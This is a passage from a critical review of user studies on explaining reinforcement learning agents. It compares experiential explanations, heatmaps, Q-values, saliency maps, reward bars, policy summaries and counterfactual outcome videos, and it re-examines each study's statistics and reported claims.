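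Ratings are most useful alongside a test. Someone who wrongly predicts what the robot will do may walk into its path if they are confident, but can ask for more information if they know they are unsure. Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong but incorrect beliefs can leave people worse off than if they had received no explanation. One way to check for this is to compare people's confidence with their accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation. The results above are a reason to add a group that receives placebic explanations, which would show whether any benefit comes from an explanation's content or just from having one.

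Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) tested explanations of how teams of agents cooperate, for example to rescue a victim and put out a fire. The explanations improved both people's answers to questions about the agents' behaviour and their ratings, which were based on the work of Hoffman and colleagues.

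In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) also combine a task with a rating. They use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action, to approximate an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty participants use the tree to work out the action for each of four game situations, and the researchers record their accuracy and response time. Participants then rate their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would rely on it fully).

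The accuracy score measures whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand the agent. A typical check is whether "feature 13" is at most 0.81, and the features are unnamed outputs of a neural network. Someone could follow every check correctly and learn nothing about ghosts or pellets. Answers are also scored against the tree's action, even where the agent would do something else. In a different game, one of the trees matched its agent in only 78% of situations. A person who trusted such a tree completely would get the top trust score but wrongly predict the agent's action in more than a fifth of situations.

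## The direct test: experiential explanations against heatmaps and Q-values

Alabdulkarim and colleagues used prediction tasks and ratings to test whether experiential explanations help people more than heatmaps or Q-values do. Their first experiment compared all three formats in a small simulated room, and their second compared experiential explanations with value estimates in Crafter. In their abstract, they claim that experiential explanations clearly did better on nearly every measure. The results support only part of that claim, and some of the printed statistics are wrong.

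### A first guess that was always wrong

The first experiment had 81 participants, aged 21 to 71, from the recruitment website Prolific. They watched an agent, drawn as a red triangle, that had to reach a green square in a room containing other coloured shapes. Touching certain shapes brought a penalty, but nobody told the participants which ones. In each of three rounds, participants saw a map, guessed whether the agent would go up or down, and wrote down why. They then saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also got an explanation.

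The researchers chose which shape was dangerous only after each participant's first guess, so that the guess was always wrong. Blue squares were dangerous for some participants and purple circles for others. The dangerous shape stayed the same for the second and third rounds, which were the only ones that counted towards the results.

This put every participant in the position of the person watching the robot. It also made the test fairly narrow, because a participant who worked out which shape the agent avoids and applied that to two new maps would get full marks.

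The experiential group saw sentences such as "going up feels safer", with a reference to the dangerous blue obstacles and a map of the route the agent had rejected. The heatmap group saw the room coloured by value, with a note that higher values were more favourable. The Q-value group saw the "Q average" for each route. The fourth group saw only the correct answer, which is itself informative.

### Two right predictions out of two

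The paper reports its results as percentages, but the group sizes must add up to 81, so the number of people behind each percentage is easy to work out.

| Group | People | Second round right | Third round right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 19 (90.48%) | 20 (95.24%) | 18 (85.71%) |
| Heatmap | 19 | 15 (78.95%) | 15 (78.95%) | 12 (63.16%) |
| Q-value | 21 | 17 (80.95%) | 17 (80.95%) | 14 (66.67%) |
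| No explanation | 20 | 15 (75.00%) | 14 (70.00%) | 11 (55.00%) |

The experiential group did best in both rounds, but the gap between 18 of 21 and 14 of 21 is only four people, which a few lucky guesses could explain.

Fisher's exact test measures how often a split at least as unlikely as the observed one would arise if the same right and wrong results were dealt out at random to two groups of the same sizes. For the number of people with both predictions right, it gives these results:

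- Experiential against heatmap: p ≈ 0.15.
- Experiential against Q-value: p ≈ 0.28.
- Experiential against no explanation: p ≈ 0.04.

Only the last difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Alabdulkarim and colleagues likewise report a significant advantage over no explanation and a non-significant one over the other formats.

The statistic they report for that advantage doesn't support it, though. They give χ² = 4.404 with three degrees of freedom, but a significant result would have to exceed 7.81. Running a Wald test on the counts in the table gives exactly 4.404, with a p-value of about 0.22. This test, common in logistic regression, checks whether the four groups differ at all. The claim therefore depends on the single comparison with p ≈ 0.04. Even that is fragile, because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction multiplies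 each p-value by three, which raises this one to about 0.13.

The three formats may still differ in how well they work. The experiential group scored 19 percentage points higher than the Q-value group, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 6 points behind to 44 points ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 19 points, a study would need about 75 people per group, and this one had about 20.

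The group with no explanation got both predictions right 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Apparently, many people could work out what the agent was avoiding just by seeing where it went. The heatmap and Q-value groups did only slightly better than the no-explanation group, so the experiment provides little evidence that either format helped.

In an earlier version of the paper, which covers only this experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues write that people with experiential explanations were "5 times as likely" to get both predictions right as people with none. That figure is a ratio of odds. The odds were 18 to 3 with the explanations and 11 to 9 without, a ratio of 4.9. In the ordinary sense of "likely", people with the explanations were about 1.6 times as likely to get both right, since 86% of them did so, compared with 55% of people with none.

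### What the first group of participants thought

After making their predictions, participants rated seven of the eight statements on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, all but the one about how to use the system. The experiential group gave the highest average ratings on every statement except the one about trust.

The clearest difference was in understandability. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experiential group averaged 4.38, significantly higher than the Q-value group (3.28) and the heatmap group (3.00). Experiential explanations also scored significantly higher than heatmaps on completeness (3.62 against 2.42) and satisfaction (3.71 against 2.63), but the paper reports no significant advantage over Q-values on either statement. Of the three results, only the one for understandability would remain significant after a correction for testing seven statements.

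Judging by the degrees of freedom, these tests included all four groups, so people who had received no explanation must also have rated the "explanations", presumably with the correct answers in mind. The paper doesn't report that the experiential-explanation group gave significantly better ratings than this group on any statement. It would be useful to know how close their ratings were, since people are sometimes as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one.

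In the earlier version, Alabdulkarim and colleagues concluded that a good explanation does not by itself increase trust. But participants rated a statement about judging when to trust the agent, so someone could disagree with the statement while trusting the agent completely.

### What they wrote

Participants also explained their predictions and commented on the explanations in their own words. Three of the researchers sorted these answers into categories separately, then settled their disagreements. The table shows whether participants' comments described the explanations as useful.

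| Group | Useful | Unclear | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 17 (80.95%) | 4 (19.05%) | 0 |
| Heatmap | 6 (31.58%) | 6 (31.58%) | 7 (36.84%) |
| Q-value | 10 (47.62%) | 3 (14.29%) | 8 (38.10%) |

This is stronger evidence than the predictions. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.003 for the difference in "useful" comments between the experiential and heatmap groups, and p ≈ 0.05 for the difference between the experiential and Q-value groups. The paper describes experiential explanations as 9 times more likely to be useful than heatmaps and 4 times more likely than Q-values. These are again ratios of odds, but the ratios of the percentages are 2.6 and 1.7.

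The comments give some idea of what went wrong with the other formats. One person in the heatmap group "tried to read the chart but found it confusing and unclear". Another objected that the map didn't explain why the agent considered one area better than another. A participant in the Q-value group asked why one route had a higher rating, and wrongly concluded that the direction mattered more than the objects in the room. Another in that group predicted "up" because it was the shorter way to the green square, although the Q averages contained nothing about distance.

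Participants in the experiential group also had questions. One asked what made the purple circles safer than the blue squares, and another asked why the blue squares were dangerous. They could not have learned much more from any explanation of this agent, because the only danger was a penalty the researchers had attached to the squares.

The researchers also checked whether people justified their predictions with the kind of information their explanation contained. In the experiential group, 71% did, compared with 21% of the heatmap group and 28% of the Q-value group. People shown heatmaps or Q-values often relied on what the agent had done before. In the earlier version of the paper, Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that the experiential group mentioned the agent's past behaviour only four times, and never for the second of the two scored predictions.

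The comparison is somewhat unfair to heatmaps. The researchers classed heatmaps as containing information about rewards, and experiential explanations as containing information about both rewards and objects. Suppose someone saw cold colours around the blue squares and wrote that the agent would avoid the squares. That would be an intelligent use of the heatmap, but it might not have counted as using the explanation because the reason concerns an object.

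It is also unclear whether using the explanation in this sense led to better predictions. The paper reports as significant that 55.88% of those who used their explanation got both predictions right. But 55 of all 81 participants, or 68%, got both right, so those who used their explanation did worse than average. In the experiential group, 84.62% of those who used their explanation got both right, almost the same as the 85.71% for the whole group. The paper also links finding an explanation useful with predicting well, reporting that 88.89% of the people who found theirs useful got both predictions right, but the table above has 33 such people, and no whole number out of 33 gives that percentage.

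### Crafter in disguise

The second experiment was a harder test. It had 96 new participants from Prolific and used Jade, the Crafter agent that has to reach a diamond. Alabdulkarim and colleagues left out heatmaps because Jade may have to pass through the same place several times while working on different tasks, so one map would not be enough. One group got local experiential explanations, which list the strongest influences over the next few steps. Another got a single value for each of Jade's options, and the third saw only the correct answer. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had 32 people.

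Many people know Minecraft and can guess that a player who has collected wood will build something with it, so the researchers replaced most of the pictures and names with unrelated ones. Trees became rocks, zombies became ducks, the table became a parrot, and the diamond became an electric torch. Water, grass and sand stayed the same.

The researchers took four decision points from Jade's route and gave each participant one of them. The experiment then went as follows:

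1. Participants guessed which of two options Jade would choose, and saw the answer with or without an explanation.
2. They answered a question about a later decision, either what Jade would do next or which option Jade would avoid.
3. They returned to the first decision and ranked the factors behind each option by their importance to Jade.
4. They rated the explanations on the same seven statements as before.

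The researchers also made small edits to the generated explanations before testing them, such as changing a tense or adding an article. The test covered four situations on one map.

### A large difference in predictions

| Group | First guess right | Later prediction right | Mean ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 13 of 32 (40.63%) | 23 of 32 (71.88%) | 1.19 |
| Agent value | 9 of 32 (28.13%) | 9 of 32 (28.13%) | 3.09 |
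| No explanation | 12 of 32 (37.50%) | 11 of 32 (34.38%) | 3.63 |

These results are unlikely to be due to chance. For the later prediction, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.001 between the experiential and agent-value groups, and p < 0.01 between the experiential group and the group that got no explanation. The paper's own overall test gives χ² = 13.327 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.001). The same kind of test gave p = 0.22 in the first experiment.

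The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.55, with a confidence interval from 1.785 to 3.326. Both are wrong, but correcting the ratio makes the result look stronger. The 2.55 is the experiential group's own odds, 23 right to 9 wrong. An odds ratio divides those odds by another group's, which gives 6.5 against agent values and 4.9 against no explanation. The interval is wrong because the paper calculates a margin of error for the logarithm of the odds but applies it to the odds themselves. The correct intervals are much wider, roughly 2.2 to 19 against agent values and 1.7 to 14 against no explanation, but both still exclude 1, which would mean no difference.

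The paper describes the experiential group as improving from 40.63% to 71.88% after seeing an explanation, but the questions before and after it were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Across all three groups, only 35% of first guesses were right, below the 50% expected from choosing between two options at random. Jade's first decision evidently surprised people. The comparison between groups on the later question is more reliable.

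### How much the explanation gave away

In the ordering task, the error is the sum of the squared differences between each participant's ranking and the correct one. If the correct order is table, pickaxe, stones and someone swaps the first two, the error is 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. With three factors to rank, as in the paper's sample explanation, random orders would have an average error of 4. The group without explanations averaged 3.63, close to guessing, while the experiential group averaged 1.19, significantly lower than in either other group.

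The test statistic reported here, F = 14.13, seems to have been calculated as if each participant's two rankings came from different people. Recalculating F from the printed averages and standard deviations gives 14.13 with 64 rankings per group, but about 7 with 32. Even the lower value would be significant, so this doesn't change the conclusion.

A more serious concern is that the influence predictors supplied both the explanation and at least part of the marking scheme. In the prediction task, the correct option was the one connected to the influence with the highest value. In the ordering task, participants ranked influences that the experiential explanation had already named. Someone who read that Jade would next prioritise building a table could do well by remembering that sentence, whether or not it was faithful to the agent.

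Alabdulkarim and colleagues deny that the explanations gave the answers away. In the reasons people wrote, they found that 41 of the 96 answers from the experiential group (42.7%) relied only on the explanation, while no answers from the other two groups did. They argue that if the explanation had contained the answers, everyone would have relied on it alone. That isn't convincing, because people often add their own reasons to information that would have been enough. But remembering what an agent is likely to do next is useful to someone who has to work near it, so a test that partly measures memory has some value.

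The disguise also affects how far the results apply elsewhere. It prevented people from succeeding by knowing Minecraft, which makes the difference between the groups easier to interpret, but it left the other two groups with almost nothing to reason from. They drew on knowledge of real objects, events in the pictures and other games, and some invented stories in which Jade was trying to escape from a cave or wanted a pet lizard or crab. Real onlookers usually recognise their surroundings. A person who sees a robot near some stairs already knows that stairs are dangerous, so an explanation would probably add less than it did here.

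### Ratings that point both ways

The experiential group predicted better, but its ratings were not clearly better. Its averages were again the most favourable on every statement except the one about trust, but the differences were not significant on six of the seven statements, including those about understandability, completeness and satisfaction.

The exception was whether the explanations had enough detail. The paper says the experiential group rated their explanations as significantly more detailed than the agent-value group rated theirs. But the averages printed beside this claim are 3.33 for the experiential group and 4.06 for the agent-value group, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, so the agent-value group gave the higher rating.

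Someone may have swapped the two numbers. Or 1 may have meant "strongly agree" in this experiment, since the survey form lists that option first. The text would then be right about which group was more favourable, but both averages would fall on the "disagree" side of the midpoint, so people in both groups would have tended to find the explanations short of detail. Neither possibility explains the reported average of 3.33, which is impossible with 32 whole-number ratings. The nearest possible averages are 3.31 and 3.34.

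Other numbers make it unclear which participants the researchers included. The paper reports that 13 of the 26 people in the experiential group, and nobody in the other groups, got both the prediction and the ordering right, but the percentages in the results imply that the experiential group had 32 people. It also gives the share of women as 32.65%, which matches 32 of 98 participants but no whole number of people out of 96. A few people may have dropped out or skipped questions. The prediction results don't depend on these figures, but the claim about detail is too uncertain to support either format.

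### What was missing

Some people in the experiential group were satisfied, including one who felt the explanations made Jade's priorities clear. Others wanted more, and one complained that the descriptions covered what Jade was doing "but not necessarily why". The researchers sorted the requests into two broad types, both of which came up in all three groups. Some people wanted to know about the game, such as its aim, its rules and what the objects did, while others wanted to know about Jade's actions, strategies and goals.

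The most revealing comment came from someone who answered every question correctly but still did not know Jade's goal. Alabdulkarim and colleagues say that requests for this kind of information aren't a shortcoming of the method, because the explanations already contained everything the predictors could provide, and treat them as a guide to what other kinds of explanation should cover. That defence is reasonable, but the comment also shows that people can get a perfect score on these tasks without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Telling this person that Jade was looking for a diamond (or, in disguise, an electric torch) might have helped more than another list of influences.

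In the first experiment, only people in the heatmap and Q-value groups complained that the explanation was hard to understand. People in all three groups, including the experiential group, asked for more information. The researchers did not test these differences between groups because too few people had commented on the form of their explanation.

### The claims in the abstract

According to the abstract, two studies showed that people given experiential explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people given "other standard types of explanation", and that participants found experiential explanations more understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and accurate. The table compares each claim with the differences that reached significance.

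| Claim | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | Only against no explanation | Against agent values and no explanation |
| More understandable | Against heatmaps and Q-values | Not significant |
| More satisfying | Against heatmaps | Not significant |
| More complete | Against heatmaps | Not significant |
| More useful | In written comments, not in ratings | Not significant |
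| More accurate | Not significant | Not significant |

The claim about predictions depends on the Crafter experiment, which compared experiential explanations only with a pair of values. Heatmaps appeared only in the first experiment, so neither experiment shows that people predict significantly better with experiential explanations than with heatmaps. "Accurate" refers to the statement that the explanations show how accurate the agent is, not to whether participants judged the explanations to be true.

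The rated advantages come mostly from the first experiment, especially the comparison with heatmaps. They are plausible because the averages in both experiments mostly favoured experiential explanations. But "more complete" describes how people rated the explanations, not how much the explanations covered. An experiential explanation names only the main influences on a route, while a heatmap shows a value for every position in the room.

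Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. The second does not replicate the first, because it used a different form of the explanation, a different task and different rival formats. Singh and colleagues later ran a study with participants, but it tested their reverse world model, which shows people what would have to be different for the agent to act as they expected. Those explanations helped people identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail, and improved their satisfaction and trust. Replicating the first experiment with about 75 people in each group would settle its main question and take little time, since each participant needed only about ten minutes.

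## Other comparisons: saliency maps, reward bars, videos and action outcomes

Neither experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues included saliency maps, reward bars or videos. Other researchers have compared these formats, mostly by asking people what an agent is trying to achieve. In two of the studies, people did best with two formats together, although the combination took the most time or was the one they liked least.

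### Fourteen decisions by a tank

The team that built the strategy-game agent with six reward types also tested how well people understood it. Anderson and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2019, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the fuller account. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none had taken an AI course or were majoring in computer science.

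The agent controls a tank on a map with four quadrants, and at each decision it must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. Whenever it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

After a 20-minute tutorial, participants worked through 14 decisions. For each one, they clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack and wrote why. They then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on which of four groups they were in. Each group had 30 to 32 people. Because the explanations came after each prediction, they could help only with later ones.

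At the end, participants described how the agent works, and the researchers marked the descriptions out of 100. They gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and deducted some for mistakes.

People who saw both formats scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005). The printed sums of squares imply a gap of about 23 points. Neither format alone led to a significant improvement. The paper doesn't directly compare the group that saw both formats with the groups that saw only one, so these results don't prove that two formats are better than one.

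It does compare everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and those who saw the bars did significantly better (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086). The marking scheme may have slightly favoured people who saw the bars. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, and reward bars are predictions of that score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen the bars.

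### What people noticed

The agent overestimated the risk of harming its allies because it had attacked at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half of the participants saw bars, so a split of eight to none is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). Still, 54 other people who saw the bars did not mention it.

The person with the highest score worked out that this led the agent to give a positive value to its own destruction, since a tank that survived might later have to attack an ally. The agent therefore chose large, healthy targets that would damage it heavily.

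Anderson and colleagues also credit the saliency maps with helping people notice that the tank became reckless when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps, but about half of all participants had seen them, so this could easily be chance. Similarly, 9 of the 13 people who noticed that the agent cared about future points had seen the reward bars, which could also easily be chance.

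Reward bars may also have helped people understand a strategy that baffled most of them. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. At all three decisions involving an enemy tank, the groups with bars made better predictions than the groups without. None of the six reward types on the bars referred to tanks, which may have helped people work out the strategy. Only 19 people predicted one of these decisions correctly, and 13 of them had seen the bars.

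### When both formats got in the way

At three other decisions, the group with both formats made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. In one of these, the tank attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations correctly chose that enemy because its health was lowest. A participant with both formats tried to combine the tank's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant.

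The paper attributes this to information overload. That is plausible, but the researchers chose the three decisions after seeing the results. If the groups' order were random at every decision, the same pattern would appear at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten. Every group did best at several decisions, and no group improved over time.

The evidence on time is stronger. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others. The group with both formats ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4%), compared with 10 (less than 1%) for the other three groups combined. At every decision, the extra time this group took was also greater than the extra time for maps alone and the extra time for bars alone added together.

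However, people with both formats could look at four rows of saliency maps, while people with saliency maps alone got one row, for the chosen action. The additional maps may account for some of the extra time, and perhaps some of the better descriptions.

People who saw only reward bars reported significantly more mental effort on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). Unexpectedly, they also predicted the agent's action in three or four of the 14 decisions, on average, by guessing what its next explanation would look like. People who saw only saliency maps did this about once. The group with both formats relied almost entirely on the bars for these guesses. It isn't clear that guessing this way made anyone's predictions more accurate.

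### Videos of selected moments

Fourteen decisions can be explained one by one, but an agent that plays a full video game makes thousands. A *policy summary* is a global explanation that shows how an agent behaves in a few selected situations, usually in short videos.

The hard part is choosing the moments. A widely used method called HIGHLIGHTS, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe in detail, looks for states where a wrong action would be costly:

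importance(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

HIGHLIGHTS runs the trained agent many times, scores the importance of every state the agent visits, and keeps the highest-scoring moments, plus a few steps before and after each one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so that similar moments don't fill the whole video.

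In the robot-and-stairs example, the most important cell is A. The best move there is worth 0.448 and stepping onto the stairs is worth −1, so its importance is 1.448. The importance of S is only 0.590 − 0.403 = 0.187. But the program can choose only from cells the robot visits, and the trained robot never visits A because it always goes down at S. Among the visited cells, D5, next to the goal, has the highest importance, at 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A short summary would therefore show the robot arriving at the goal and perhaps setting off from S. The onlooker could watch all of it without learning why the robot avoids the upper route.

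Summaries do better at showing how capable an agent is. In earlier tests with Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for different lengths of time, HIGHLIGHTS videos helped people pick out the better agent.

### Adding saliency maps or reward bars to a summary

Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps made these videos more useful. Participants watched Pac-Man agents in either important or typical moments, with or without a saliency map overlaid. They then judged which of two agents played better and described an agent's strategy.

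The choice of moments made a large difference. People who saw important moments did better on both tasks and were more satisfied. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that they helped people identify what information an agent was using.

This is a test of one type of saliency map, which has a known weakness. The method traces the network's output back through its layers. A scrambling test by Huber and colleagues showed that the maps depended too little on the last layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action. As a result, a map looks much the same whichever action it is supposed to explain, so people could hardly learn from it why the agent turned left instead of right.

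*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which shares three researchers with the saliency study, replaced the maps with reward bars. It reports two experiments with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One had 127 participants and used agents driving on a simulated motorway, and the other had 159 participants and used Pac-Man agents. As before, four groups saw important or typical moments, with or without the reward bars.

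The researchers trained the agents on different rewards so that, for example, one car prioritized speed and another prioritized the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent prioritized, or that it prioritized neither.

This time the reward bars helped. On the motorway, both groups with bars did significantly better than both groups without them (p-values between 0.014 and 0.018), and in Pac-Man the advantage was larger (p < 0.001). Choosing important moments over typical ones made a significant overall difference only in Pac-Man, and only for people without bars (p = 0.002).

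The researchers suggest that important moments may still help when an agent's preferences are close. The table shows how often people got two such comparisons right. In one, a car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. In the other, a Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills.

| What people saw | Car: speed over lane changes | Pac-Man: ghosts over pills |
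|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Typical moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

Random guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so even the most successful group in the Pac-Man comparison did no better than guessing, and the other groups were misled more often. The result for the car is more encouraging, but the paper's confidence intervals are wide for all the groups.

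People without bars watched videos, while people with bars saw still images because the bars change at every moment. This difference complicates the main result. The benefit could come partly from having a single frame to study. But the bars may also help more than they seem to, since the people who saw them couldn't see the movement.

The task also suited reward bars unusually well. Participants had to judge which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars show the expected amount of each reward side by side. In the Pac-Man experiment, the researchers even used the agents' Q-values, along with their actions, to decide which answers were correct. They acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task.

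Participants did not seem to notice the benefit. On the motorway, satisfaction and confidence were about the same in all four groups. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in three groups, and 4.93 in the group that saw typical moments without bars. People who watched videos of important moments were about as satisfied as people who saw bars, although they understood the agent's priorities less well.

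### Showing what would have happened instead

An ordinary policy summary shows only what the agent did. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, add what would have happened if it had acted differently. Their method, COViz, works as follows:

1. At each moment of a simulated drive, the program records the agent's best action and its second-best action.
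2. It forces the agent to take the second-best action, then lets the policy choose for the next few steps. The study used seven steps.
3. It returns to the original moment and carries on with the agent's real choice.
4. The resulting video shows both outcomes at once, with the alternative car as a red rectangle that separates from the real one.

Experiential explanations also start by simulating an alternative, but they turn the simulation into a sentence, whereas COViz leaves the viewer to interpret it. That could mislead someone watching the robot. If the program forced the robot up to A, the robot would get past the stairs safely four times out of five and reach the goal two moves sooner than by the lower route, so the video would usually make the robot's actual choice look like a mistake. COViz records one alternative run for each moment, so a serious but unlikely danger will usually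 be missing from the video.

The alternative can also be too similar to the real run. When the researchers chose moments by comparing Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the car tended to return to its original path straight after the forced action. They therefore chose moments where the two runs led to states with very different values:

importance(s) = |V(state after the real run) − V(state after the alternative run)|

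The experiments used agents that drove on a motorway and received rewards for speed, lane changes and being in the right-hand lane. Their three sets of rewards were the same as those of three agents in the earlier reward-bar study. For each agent, participants saw four moments and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. In the first experiment, 115 people each saw one type of display for all the agents. In the second, 49 people each saw outcome videos for one agent, reward bars for another and both together for a third.

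| Display | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Satisfaction (1–7), first | Satisfaction (1–7), second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 31% | – | 5.40 | – |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

In both experiments, combining reward bars with outcome videos did significantly better than either format alone (p < 0.001 in all four comparisons). The two formats did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064). The combination helped most with an agent whose preference for the right-hand lane was easy to confuse with a preference for changing lanes.

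Amitai and colleagues write that both single formats were better than random guessing. That is true only if people could also answer that the agent had no preference, as they could in the earlier study. With only two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and both formats scored below that.

The combined display had a large advantage in both experiments, but the video may not account for all of it. According to the paper's description, the bars-only display covered only the action the agent chose, while the combined display also included bars for the alternative. If so, some of the improvement may come from the additional bars, which let people see what the agent would have gained or lost by acting differently. In the second experiment, people also always saw the combined display last, after practising with the other two. The first experiment avoids that problem and gives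 nearly the same result.

Participants' preferences did not match their performance. In the second experiment, 28 of the 49 participants ranked outcome videos first, and 26 ranked the combination last. One person called the combination "too confusing", although others said they understood the agent only with both. In the first experiment, ordinary summaries had the highest average satisfaction but the lowest accuracy. None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence was significant.

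The result also depends on which moments people see. In another experiment, the researchers picked moments at random from the agents' drives. All the formats helped about equally when these moments happened to be informative, but when they were not, people did worse than chance with every format except the combination.

### Guessing what Ms. Pac-Man is after

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning) compared four explanation formats on the same agents. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They included the last goal, which makes no sense to a human player, because someone debugging an agent also needs to recognise irrational behaviour.

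Each of the 100 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered four questions with every format. A question consisted of a situation from the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, and participants chose one of the four goals. The formats were:

- **Example video:** a clip of how the agent behaved in a similar situation during training.
- **TRD summary:** text and a graph describing the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps.
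- **Next action:** a sentence stating what the agent will do next.
- **Saliency map:** a map made with SARFA, the method that screens out features with no specific bearing on the chosen action.

The table gives the results. The third and fourth columns cover only answers that people marked as "confident" or "very confident".

| Format | Correct goal | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1–5) |
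|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| TRD summary | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People did clearly better than that for every goal only with the example videos, and even then they had trouble with goals that lead to similar behaviour. They recognised the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5%. They mistook the dot-eater for the hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

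Most of the TRD summary's advantage over guessing came from one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one that expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. People identified it 50.5% of the time, while accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. The graphs should also distinguish those goals, since an agent rewarded for every step it survives expects a steady stream of rewards, while one that hunts ghosts expects a few isolated ones. But people would need to know how each goal translates into rewards and then look for that pattern.

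Descriptions of the next action worked well only for the agent with the survival goal, which people identified correctly 46.5% of the time. But people chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions with this format, so they would often have been right about that agent without learning anything from the description.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. This is consistent with the chess experiment by Puri and colleagues, where players used SARFA's maps only to find the best move. Someone looking at a saliency map of Ms. Pac-Man has to work out why a dot or a ghost is bright, and a nearby ghost could matter to an agent whose goal is to eat it, avoid it or be caught by it.

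People were overconfident, especially with the less useful formats. With saliency maps, they were confident in nearly half of their answers but got only 24% of those right. With descriptions of the next action, they were right 20.8% of the time when they felt very confident, less often than when they felt unsure. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy only for example videos, where accuracy mostly rose with confidence.

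The ratings were just as unreliable. People said they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the example videos, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the descriptions. They may have been rating how easy it was to understand a sentence such as "Ms. Pac-Man will move left." They gave the TRD summary the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, yet it had the second-highest accuracy.

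The researchers list several limitations. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and four questions per format gave little data on each person. The researchers asked comprehension questions at the start but did not check later whether participants were still paying attention. The agents also occasionally made moves that did not suit their goals, which could have misled participants who interpreted the explanation correctly.

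The experiment also had no group that simply watched the agents play. The example videos show real behaviour from the agent's training, and people may be able to recognise a ghost hunter from any clip of it hunting ghosts. The experiment shows that seeing several seconds of behaviour is much more informative about a goal than a map or a sentence about the next move, but it can't show whether finding a *similar* situation, the distinctive part of the method, adds anything.

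### Which results can be compared

The percentages in these studies can't be used to rank the explanations, because the tasks and participants differed. Reward bars led to 45% correct answers on the motorway, where people compared two rewards, and TRD summaries led to 34.9% in Ms. Pac-Man, where people chose among four goals. Some participants were students who spent up to two hours in a lab, while the median participant in the Ms. Pac-Man survey finished in 14 minutes.

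The safest comparisons are therefore between groups in the same experiment. Across studies, the fairest comparison is probably between the two motorway studies, which used three of the same sets of rewards, asked nearly the same question and recruited people in the same way. In both, people with reward bars did better than people with ordinary summaries, though Amitai and colleagues don't report whether that difference was significant. The two studies also come from overlapping teams, so a replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

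In the two policy-summary studies, reward bars helped a great deal and saliency maps hardly at all. This difference may not be due to the format alone, because the later study also replaced videos with still images and asked a question that suited the bars. Anderson and colleagues tested the formats more fairly by giving both to people who were judging the same agent. Their results also favor the bars, but less decisively.

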